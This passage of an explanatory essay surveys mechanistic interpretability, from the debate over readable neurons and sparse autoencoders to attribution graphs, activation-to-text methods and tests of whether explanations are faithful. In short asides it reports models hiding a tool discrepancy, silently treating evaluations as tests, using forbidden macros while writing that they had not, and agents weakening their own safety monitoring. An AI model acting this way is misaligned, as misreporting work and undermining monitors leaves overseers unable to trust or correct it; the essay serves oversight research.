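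The worry is that someone patient enough can connect anything to anything in four or five steps. If a mixture counts as clean whenever someone finds such a path, the claim can't be proved wrong. Cammarata answers that he has watched neurons during training and seen them expand from one thing to related things. He could have seen a different order, since broccoli might have come first if the packing were arbitrary. But even if he is right about how a neuron developed, a person who sees it fire today still has to work out whether a flower or a vegetable caused it.

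### Auditing a language model

Most neurons in a language model are in each layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks. Attention heads, also in each layer, carry information from one token to another. Both the MLP blocks and the attention heads read from and add to a running list of numbers called the *residual stream*. In many recent models, each neuron computes two weighted sums, passes one of them (the gate) through a function that brings negative values close to zero, and then multiplies the two results. The product can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two directions may have different uses, so researchers count each neuron as having two *poles*.

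From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles had one main job, not counting minor uses connected with that job. Around 7% more had two related jobs, and he could not yet explain the remaining 2–4%. He says results were similar in models with up to trillions of parameters.

He qualifies these numbers more than most of the people who repeated them. The share depends on what counts as one thing, and above all on how weak an activation the auditor includes. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats, and one for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The tool also made mistakes in the other direction. It counted some firings of the Titanic neuron as unrelated when the neuron was predicting the word "boat", because the tool looked only at the preceding text. In small samples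 that he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered strong activations. He didn't think a single score was important, and gave one because early reviewers felt lost without it.

The gap between the 1.7% of 2023 and the 90% doesn't mean that neurons have become fifty times clearer, because the models, the tools and the question were all different. An auditor who asks whether a neuron's uses are related will pass many neurons that no short description fits well.

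Others had returned to neurons before Cammarata. The researchers who traced the 9.11 mistake to dates and Bible verses used descriptions of single neurons. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that an explanation built from MLP neurons needs no more parts than one built from sparse-autoencoder features, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on one task.

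### Goodfire's measurements

The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, came out on 10 November. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. In each layer of such a model, a router sends each token to a few of many separate blocks of neurons, called experts.

They first tested how many neurons matter at any one moment. On each run of the network they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. They also found that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is extreme, above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. This makes weak activations less of a problem, because if the model hardly depends on the Titanic neuron's faint response to steam engines, an explanation can perhaps leave it out. However, the loss is an average over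 a great deal of text, so a behaviour that appears once in a million tokens could vanish or get worse with almost no change in the loss.

To see what each neuron does when it fires, Tigges and colleagues next traced which earlier neurons drove it on a given occasion and which later neurons used its output. They called the result a subcircuit and grouped similar subcircuits into *modes*. Two texts that seem unrelated belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same part in processing both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one whose effects far outweighed the others'. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but they say that even these have few modes.

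A method that finds a clear explanation for every neuron might find one for anything. To check for this, the study also applies its method to random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons. If these mixtures sorted into modes as neatly as single neurons do, the neatness would come from the method. Tests on randomly initialised networks guard against a similar mistake. The evidence in favour of neurons is therefore how much better they score than the mixtures, since a high score for neurons alone would prove little.

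In the last set of tests, AI agents experimented on neurons and described them in plain language, and the researchers tested how useful the descriptions were. Given only a neuron's description, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage was one that made the neuron fire or random text. This is a fairly easy test, because random text seldom mentions a specific topic such as Colorado, so even a rough description would do well.

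The simulation test is harder. The researchers switched a neuron off, which damages the model's predictions, and then put back activations that a model had predicted token by token from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a method could at best repair. So a description of a sentence or two captures much of what the neuron contributes when it fires strongly, but misses about a quarter. The agents could also write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens of real text. This is perhaps the most impressive of the three, because a text based on a wrong idea of what the neuron detects would be unlikely to do so.

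testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, praised the work but wanted to know which texts it had used. People took up interpretability partly in order to anticipate what models will do in situations nobody has tried. The post therefore asks for tests on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, on gibberish, on the odd tokens that make models malfunction and on prompts written to get round safeguards. A neuron that means "Colorado" in a travel guide may mean something else in a string of nonsense.

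### Reading what a neuron adds

Support also came from outside Goodfire, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) by Jasmine Shone, who did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme for researchers, and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic. They address three reasons for giving up on neurons: a neuron often fires on several unrelated inputs, the way a model represents a concept can change from one layer to the next, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons. Their answer to all three is to look at both what makes a neuron fire and what it contributes to the output.

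Whenever an MLP neuron fires, it adds a list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. The list is fixed once training is over, so a researcher can try to work out which words it makes more likely.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for a question about a password-cracking tool and also for a question about the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the word "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper and tradition names John as the author of the Gospel. The usual method, which looks at when a neuron fires, fails here because the inputs are unrelated, and the automated description of when this neuron fires doesn't help.

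Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved a neuron's output to a different layer, it kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were spread across neurons, and making a model get one wrong usually required changing many of them. But the neurons involved generally stood for things related to the fact, so a researcher could still follow how the model recalled it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap also tried using neurons in safety work.

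Whether the John neuron is "clean" depends on what it is used for. Its effect on the next word is easy to describe, but a safety auditor who saw it fire couldn't tell from that whether the model was dealing with password cracking or Scripture. The 1% is a share of sampled cases, based on counting unrelated concepts in what a neuron adds. It doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90% of poles, which measures something else.

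*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) suggests that models do store features in superposition, but in the residual stream rather than in MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that the need for compression is much greater in the residual stream, and that superposition everywhere would create too much noise. Correcting the resulting errors would probably use more resources than superposition saved. Linsefors also notes that a method for splitting up a model's weights finds fewer active components in the MLP blocks than there are neurons, so a neuron needn't handle more than one.

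The French recipes show how this could work. The two stored numbers mix features together, but each of the three readouts represents exactly one feature. If the stored pair is like the residual stream and the readouts are like neurons, the same network would have superposition in its residual stream and neurons that each represent one feature. Researchers could then drop the old account of neurons and keep the mathematics behind it. But Cammarata's title would be too broad, since the residual stream is also part of the network.

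### Larger models need more neurons

All the sparsity figures in Goodfire's study come from one model. In the post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a group writing as inneratom-ai tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The group let loss rise by 2.9%, Goodfire's figure, and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token.

In all four families of *dense* models (the ordinary kind, without experts), the share of neurons needed fell as the models grew, so larger models are cleaner by that measure. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed rose about twentyfold.

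| Family | Range of sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

To understand the explanation of a single token, a person would have to read the descriptions of all 286,000 of those neurons, which at one second each would take more than three days without sleep.

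The group also found that Goodfire's figure understates the share of active neurons the model keeps. Goodfire kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, but left intact an extra expert that is always on. Counting that expert, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or about 12% if all the neurons are ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sorts the tokens before they reach the neurons. The group hasn't yet checked this in Goodfire's model, where the routing depends much less on what the token is, so the same may not hold there.

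### Do readable neurons make a readable network?

The essay drew attention well beyond the field. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of MIT Technology Review's coverage, quotes one researcher calling it a major moment in scientific history. Others were less impressed. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Chris Potts of Stanford thought it was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports his objection that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far.

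The measurements published in November partly answer Potts's charge that the claim was a hunch. They do less to answer his other complaint, which is close to Hilton's. Hilton's figure can't be exact, because there is no agreed way to measure a percentage of a model's workings. But it doesn't conflict with Cammarata's 90%, because Cammarata counts neurons that someone can label, while Hilton estimates how much of what the model does anyone can explain.

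The nine-number network shows that knowing what each neuron does is not enough to know what the network computes. Its hidden neurons are easy to read, since h1 counts the inputs that are on and h2 fires when both are. If the last weight is changed from −2 to −1, both labels remain exactly right, but the output with both inputs on is now 1, and the network computes "at least one input is on". Someone who knew only the labels could not tell which of the two functions the network had learned. They would also need the weights that connect the neurons, and would have to work out what the neurons and weights compute together.

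Cammarata would agree with that much, since he wants researchers to study circuits as well as neurons, with AI agents running experiments at scale. According to *Media Monitor*, he has also conceded that some people took his claims too far, that he is not offering a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. It is quick to work out what two hidden neurons do together, but nobody knows how to do this, beyond selected cases, for hundreds of thousands of neurons per token plus the attention heads, which descriptions of neurons leave out.

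Some direct evidence that combinations of neurons matter comes from AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares explanations of AlexNet based on single neurons with explanations based on the main directions in which its activations vary together. The single-neuron explanations gave a less complete account of what the network does and were harder for people to understand. AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, so Cammarata could reply that it belongs to the messy generation. The same comparison on a current language model would be stronger evidence.

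Weinberg's glass of water is the sceptics' best argument, because a record of every molecule in it would still not show turbulence. Cammarata's side can fairly answer that a label such as "Colorado" or "facing the camera" is already far above the level of molecules. A handful of such labels was enough to find the fault in the case of 9.11 and 9.9, but the researchers knew which mistake they were looking for.

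testingthewaters proposes a simple standard for the harder cases: an explanation should tell a person more about what the model will do than they would learn by just reading the prompt. Suppose that OpenAI had a good label for every neuron in the agents that weakened its safety monitoring. The labels might show that neurons for "permission" and "safeguard" were firing at the time. But the agents were weighing up whether to preserve the safeguards, so anyone who had read their instructions and their reasoning would have expected that. What OpenAI wanted to know was why the weighing came out as it did.

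## How much of a network can researchers explain today?

Researchers can almost completely explain a few tiny networks that each do a single task. For large language models, they can name many of the parts and sometimes work out how the model produced a particular answer, but they cannot explain the whole model.

### A network that adds on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. The network adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, which means that the answer is their sum, minus 113 if the sum is 113 or more. For example, 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. There are 12,769 possible pairs. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them, and it eventually got nearly all the others right too.

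The researchers found that the network turns numbers into angles. On a dial with 113 evenly spaced marks, the mark for 100 is at 318.6 degrees and the mark for 50 is at 159.3 degrees. The two angles add up to 477.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 117.9 degrees, and the mark at 117.9 degrees is 37. A full turn doesn't change the position on the dial, just as adding 113 doesn't change the answer.

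The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, which are the coordinates of a point on the dial. To add two angles x and y, it uses a rule from school trigonometry,

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

and the matching rule for sines. The attention heads and neurons compute these products approximately. The last step gives every possible answer c a score proportional to

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

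where k, the frequency, is the number of times the marks 0 to 112 go round the dial. If c is the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113. The angle is then either zero or exactly k full turns, and the cosine is 1, its highest possible value. Any other c leaves part of a turn over, so its score is lower.

With a single frequency, the right answer wins only narrowly. At k = 14, the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998, because it is 8 away from 37, and 8 steps of 14 marks come to 112, one mark short of a full turn. The network gets round this by adding up the scores from five frequencies. For 100 + 50 they come out as follows:

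| Possible answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.0 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 53 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

No wrong answer gets a higher total than 53 does, so the right one wins easily. (The table counts the frequencies equally, while the real network gives some of them more weight than others.)

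This formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Nanda and colleagues also found that 433 of the 512 neurons closely follow a single frequency. When they replaced those neurons with formulas, the loss rose by only 3% and the accuracy stayed the same. Removing any of the five frequencies made the network much worse, but keeping only those five cut the loss by 70%. So most of what the formula leaves out seems to be left over from training and unnecessary. However, nobody has described the other 79 neurons as simply.

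The explanation also showed why this network grokked, meaning that it first memorised sums and then, late in training, suddenly became able to solve new ones. Once the researchers knew which frequencies to look for, they could measure how much the network relied on them during training. The network gradually developed the circular method between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while its performance on new sums hardly changed. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as a penalty on large weights removed the remaining memorised answers.

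### Clocks and pizzas

Researchers call this method the Clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and reported that some used another method. A "Pizza" network finds the point halfway between the two numbers on the dial instead of adding their angles. All pairs with the same sum have their halfway points on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify which slice of the pizza contains the point to get the sum.

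The Pizza method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the dial. On an ordinary clock face, the centre is halfway between 1 and 7 and also halfway between 2 and 8, but the two pairs have different sums. A Pizza network gets around this by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite each other. In one network, a single circle gave the right answer 32.8% of the time, and three circles together did so 91.4% of the time. For each circle alone, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in that network's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

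Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) disputed this apparently clear case of two networks learning different algorithms for one task. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they downloaded a Clock and a Pizza from the earlier study and examined whole groups of neurons instead of one neuron at a time. In both networks, the input to each group was close to the sum of the two points on the dial, which is how the Pizza method begins. The researchers concluded that the two designs use the same algorithm, and that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

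Researchers still disagree about the middle step of the best-studied toy network. They agree that the network represents the input numbers as points on circles, at a handful of frequencies, and that its output scores peak at the correct sum. That is enough to predict the network's answers, but identifying its algorithm would require resolving the disagreement about the middle step.

Switching from addition to multiplication held researchers up for years. Networks learn to multiply modulo a prime just as well as they learn to add, but when researchers looked for a few frequencies in the multiplying networks, they found every frequency and concluded that the method must be different and harder to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they were looking for the wrong kind of frequency. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so you can multiply them by adding the exponents.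 This gives 3⁵, which is 5 modulo 7, the same as 2 × 6 = 12. If you relabel the numbers by their exponents, only a few frequencies matter, and the network turns out to be adding the exponents. Researchers had all the weights throughout but hadn't thought of relabelling the numbers.

Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain one small network that performs a single task, and they said that larger models would require automated methods.

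### Splitting activations into features

Sparse autoencoders were the first such method that researchers applied to a commercial model on a large scale. They are meant for models that store features in superposition (which, as the dispute over Cammarata's essay shows, may be rarer than people thought). The procedure goes like this:

1. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record its activations at one place, such as the residual stream in a middle layer.
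2. The autoencoder takes each recorded list of numbers and computes a strength for every one of its features. A ReLU or something similar sets most of the strengths to zero.
3. It multiplies each strength by a list of numbers belonging to that feature (the feature's arrow) and adds the results, to rebuild the original activations.
4. Training adjusts the autoencoder to lower a loss with two parts, the error in the rebuilt activations and a penalty for using many features at once.
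5. A person or another language model then reads the texts on which each feature is strongest and gives it a label.

In the French recipe example, the network stored the pair (0.5, 0.87). A good autoencoder would rewrite that pair as 1 × French + 1 × recipe, which rebuilds it exactly and gives each part a readable label. But an autoencoder with a spare feature could assign it to French recipes, and would then incur the penalty for one feature instead of two. The list of features therefore depends on both the model and how many features the researchers allow.

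Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Some features responded to a famous place or person in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoders had learned only from text. Others responded to sarcasm or to errors in code. The researchers could also test a feature's effect by turning it up. When Anthropic turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought the bridge into unrelated conversations.

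Amodei says researchers found over 30 million features in this model, and guesses that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If he is right, they found about 3% of them. Even 30 million is a generous count, because about 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder never became active in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves about 12 million that did.

The labels are also inexact. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that most of the time when the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. The label is based on the text that activates the feature most strongly, and it fits that text well. But an auditor who saw the feature weakly active and concluded that the model was representing the bridge would usually be wrong.

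Autoencoders also fail to rebuild some of a model's activations. Researchers can measure how much this matters by replacing the real activations with the rebuilt ones and seeing how well the model performs. *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that when this was done to GPT-4 with an autoencoder of 16 million features, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. That is a large loss. The model was still fluent, but the features missed some of what made it better than its predecessors.

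A sparse autoencoder gives researchers a partial list of the features a model represents at one layer. It doesn't show how those features became active or how later layers use them.

### Tracing one answer

Anthropic developed attribution graphs to see how features affect each other. An attribution graph is a diagram of the features involved in producing one answer, with arrows showing which features contributed to which. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which the company published in March 2025, applies these graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

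To make this kind of diagram, the researchers train a substitute for the model's MLP blocks, built from features like those of a sparse autoencoder, to reproduce the blocks' output. They run a prompt and record which features are active and where each attention head gets its information. If they keep those sources of information fixed, they can calculate how much each feature contributed to another by multiplying and adding. They discard the weak contributions and group similar features, which leaves a diagram small enough to read. Finally, they suppress or replace some of the features in the real model to check that the answer changes as the diagram implies.

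Amodei gives the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" as an example. The feature for Dallas activates a feature for Texas, and the features for Texas and for capitals together activate Austin. The model could also have given this answer by memorising a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the answer alone doesn't show how the model reached it. The researchers tested this explanation by replacing the Texas features with ones for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

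The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and published examples such as Dallas come from that quarter. Even a good graph doesn't explain why the attention heads got their information from one word and not another, because the method holds them fixed. Whatever the substitute fails to reproduce appears as an unlabeled error. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so a question about the capital of the state containing Chicago would need its own. In 2025, Amodei wrote that he expected a model to contain millions of circuits, of which people had found a small number by hand.

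Researchers have since used attribution graphs on a much larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, to find out why it misreported the result of a calculation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a code-running tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. In the graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model was reading the question. The model had worked out the answer before using the tool, and its own answer influenced the reply more than the tool's did.

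That is a pretty good explanation of this one output. It also suggests that the same thing might happen with other sums the model can do without help. But it doesn't explain why the model didn't mention the discrepancy, which is probably what a user would most like to know.

### Turning activations into sentences

Experts need a long time to read features and graphs. The natural language autoencoder, the main subject of the same paper, produces ordinary sentences instead. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, receives the activations at a single token and writes a short description. The other, the reconstructor, estimates the original activations from that description alone.

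Neither copy can do this at first, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began by training both on summaries of the text that the target model had been reading. The verbaliser then generated descriptions and received a higher reward the closer the reconstructor got to the original activations. The idea is that the reconstructor can rebuild the activations only if the description contains the information in them. By the end of training, the reconstructor could use the descriptions to recover between 60% and 80% of the variation in the activations of Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Each of these autoencoders reads only one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model.

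The most useful result came from a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions kept mentioning Russian, often long before the model had written any and before the user had said anything that pointed to Russia. The researchers suspected that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. Finding this cause in the data let them explain the whole behaviour and know what to repair, but they still couldn't list the steps by which the network went from an English question to a Russian answer.

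The method also detects things that a model represents but doesn't write down. On 10 of 16 safety and capability tests, more than 5% of transcripts had descriptions suggesting that Opus 4.6 was treating the situation as a test. On 7 of those 10, the model never wrote anything to that effect. While checking a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, the researchers examined a task whose instructions forbade macros (short commands that stand for longer ones). The model used one anyway and added a line to its code saying it hadn't. The descriptions at that point were about misleading whoever graded the work, but the model's written output didn't mention this.

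The method's weakness is that the verbaliser's output includes fabricated claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, it included the name of a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more often right than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared at several neighbouring tokens. These findings cover only claims about the text, which the researchers could check against the text itself. They have no such record of what the model was representing, so they cannot measure how often claims about that are fabricated.

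They tested some descriptions by editing them. Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activations at the end of that line already mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model's new line ended with "mouse" or "house". The description had therefore captured something the model was using, but the failures suggest it had also missed something.

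The verbaliser is itself a large neural network that nobody can explain, so researchers are using one black box to describe another. It writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so covering more than about ten thousand tokens of a conversation is impractical. A description also shows only what the activations contain at one point, not what algorithm the model is carrying out. For example, nobody could work out the rule for adding on a circle from a description like "the model is doing modular arithmetic".

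### Words that a model is ready to use

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens, a way to read activations that takes less computation. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a slight change in the activations would affect the model's chances of producing each word, either immediately or later in the text. They average the results over a thousand prompts so that the table doesn't depend on any single context. Multiplying an activation by this table ranks words by how much the activation tends to raise the model's chances of producing them.

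For example, given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8" without writing "spider", but "spider" appears near the top of the list in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the part of the activations for "spider" with the part for "ant", the answer changed to "6". Across 50 questions with a similar unspoken step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list in the order that the calculation requires.

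Only about 25 of these words are meaningfully active at any one time. Together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations, and the lens can't read the rest. But the part it can read matters more for some tasks than its size suggests. When the researchers removed the ten strongest words at each token over a wide range of layers, Sonnet 4.5 failed almost all the questions with an unspoken step. It could still judge whether a review was positive or negative, and it answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

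A model can also do a good deal that doesn't show up in the list. For example, Sonnet 4.5 can continue a passage and break each line at the right width, which requires it to track how many characters it has written. No numbers appear in the list while it does this, and swapping one number for another doesn't affect where it breaks the lines. If someone asks it how long a line is, the numbers appear, and swapping them changes the answer. The model has the count both times, but the count is in a form the lens can detect only when someone asks about it.

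The researchers therefore don't recommend relying on the lens alone to catch a misbehaving model. A harmful habit might become as automatic as breaking lines, and then no word in the lens's list would reveal it. The lens also covers only concepts that have a single-token name, and it lists words without showing how they relate. The relations are easy to guess for "spider", "legs" and "eight", but "user", "permission" and "delete" could come from a model that is about to ask for permission or from one that is about to act without it. Some lists make no sense to anyone, including nearly all of those from roughly the first third of the layers. The researchers don't know whether those layers contain nothing that could be put into words or whether the lens fails to read what is there.

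## How can anyone tell whether an explanation of a network is true?

An explanation of a network can be clear, detailed and false. "It counts how many inputs are on" is a good explanation of the nine-number network. It would look just as good for the comparing network, but it would be false, because that network gives the same four answers without counting.

Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it describes what the network computes and doesn't merely sound plausible. To test this, they use the explanation to predict what will happen when they change the input or some part inside the network. Changing the inputs to 0.5, for example, showed that the comparing network doesn't count. A change inside the network shows this even with ordinary inputs. With both inputs on and the second hidden neuron held at zero, the counting network outputs 2, because nothing is subtracted from its count,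 while the comparing network still outputs 0. The swap of Texas for California, which made the model answer "Sacramento", was a test of this kind.

An explanation that passes a test can be trusted for changes similar to those tested. It may still fail for other changes, so an explanation can be more or less faithful.

### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

One easy check is to apply an explanation method to a network that has learned nothing. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) did this with heat maps, which mark the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much the score for a label such as "bird" would change if each pixel changed slightly. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and drew the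 maps again. A network with random weights can't recognise birds, so if the original map explained how the trained network recognised them, the new map should look very different.

The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed, while those from plain gradients and ordinary GradCAM did. The bird was still visible in the maps from two other methods, but the pixels that counted for and against the answer had become thoroughly mixed up.

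For one of these methods, the reason is that it multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the black pixels have a value of 0, so the product is 0 whatever the weights are, and the digit stands out on the map of any network. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained network, and found that some of the maps were strikingly similar to it.

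*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the result depends on the task. The study used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the right label. Guided Backpropagation passed on these pictures because it marked the relevant object and gave a visibly different map for a random network. A method that fails on one kind of picture may still be useful on another. Passing also proves little, because nobody knows what the correct map would look like.

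Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, call this the ground-truth problem. They suggest first checking that each method gives consistent explanations in related cases, then checking whether different methods give the same explanation. The order matters because several methods can agree and all be wrong, for example if they all mostly trace the edges in an image.

The same problem arises with language models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on models with up to about 7 billion parameters and on copies with randomised weights. A language model wrote a label for each feature, then used the label to judge whether the highlighted words in a text were the right ones. In many settings, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from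 the trained models.

Those labels weren't necessarily false. A random network still turns the same word into the same numbers each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "Tuesday" in it, and the label "Tuesday" will score well. When the researchers gave each word fresh random numbers each time it appeared, the scores fell to about the level of chance. The trained models did differ from their random copies in one respect, as their features became less tied to single words in later layers. So a high score shows that a label fits a feature, but it doesn't show that the network learned anything worth explaining. In its study of readable neurons, Goodfire compared neurons with random mixtures to guard against this mistake.

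### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) collects many such cases. It is named after a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. Similarly, if a test passes 1 in 20 unrelated neurons by chance, somebody who screened 286,000 neurons for a link with deception should expect about 14,300 to pass even if none had one.

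A standard correction removes that mistake, but it doesn't fix the harder cases, because a random network really does carry information about its input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this with probes, small classifiers that learn to read some property from a network's activations. Probes on BERT, an older Google language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance at every layer. But probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights also did well, and no layer of the trained model was statistically distinguishable from them. When the probes identified parts of speech instead, only the trained model's middle layers were distinguishable from the random copies.

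The test itself takes one line:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. A small p means random weights would rarely do so well.

A similar experiment tested whether a small model has an internal map of the world. A probe accounted for about 45% of the variation in places' latitude and longitude using only the numbers that represent their names at the model's input, before any layer had processed them. Random layers lowered this to about 38%. The later trained layers did better than the random ones, so the model had learned some geography beyond what came with the names, but less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

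Probes can also find information that makes no difference to the output. In the comparing network, one hidden neuron is active when only the first input is on, and the other when only the second is. A probe could therefore identify with perfect accuracy which input was on, although the network gives the same output either way.

### When several explanations fit

Even careful interventions on a trained network may leave more than one explanation that fits the results. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the available data could determine a single value for it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example small enough to check by hand. A network copies its input, X, into two neurons, A and B, and its output is on if either neuron is on. If a researcher switches B off, the network still gives every right answer using A alone. If a colleague switches A off instead, the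 network does the same using B. The first could conclude that A is the circuit responsible, and the second that B is.

| | X on, nothing forced | X off, A forced on | X off, B forced on |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the network outputs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction of "A does it" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Prediction of "B does it" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Prediction of "either is enough" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Preferring simple explanations doesn't help, because "A does it" and "B does it" are equally simple and both wrong. Forcing each neuron on while the input is off reveals the correct explanation. In a large network, though, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations. Such networks often have spare pathways, so when someone deactivates a component, others sometimes take over.

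An earlier study by members of the same group, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), counted the explanations that fit one small network. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", the same function as the nine-number network. They isolated every possible sub-network and found 85 that computed the function perfectly alone. On average, the neurons in each could be consistently read as logical steps, such as "and" and "or", in about 536 ways, giving some 45,500 explanations in all. The researchers then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' steps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

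As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations of the first kind rose from 38 to 910,000. No network in the experiment had exactly one such explanation.

These toy networks have far more capacity than they need, so a language model may have fewer competing explanations. The study found some evidence for this, as networks that had to learn several functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions. But when Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

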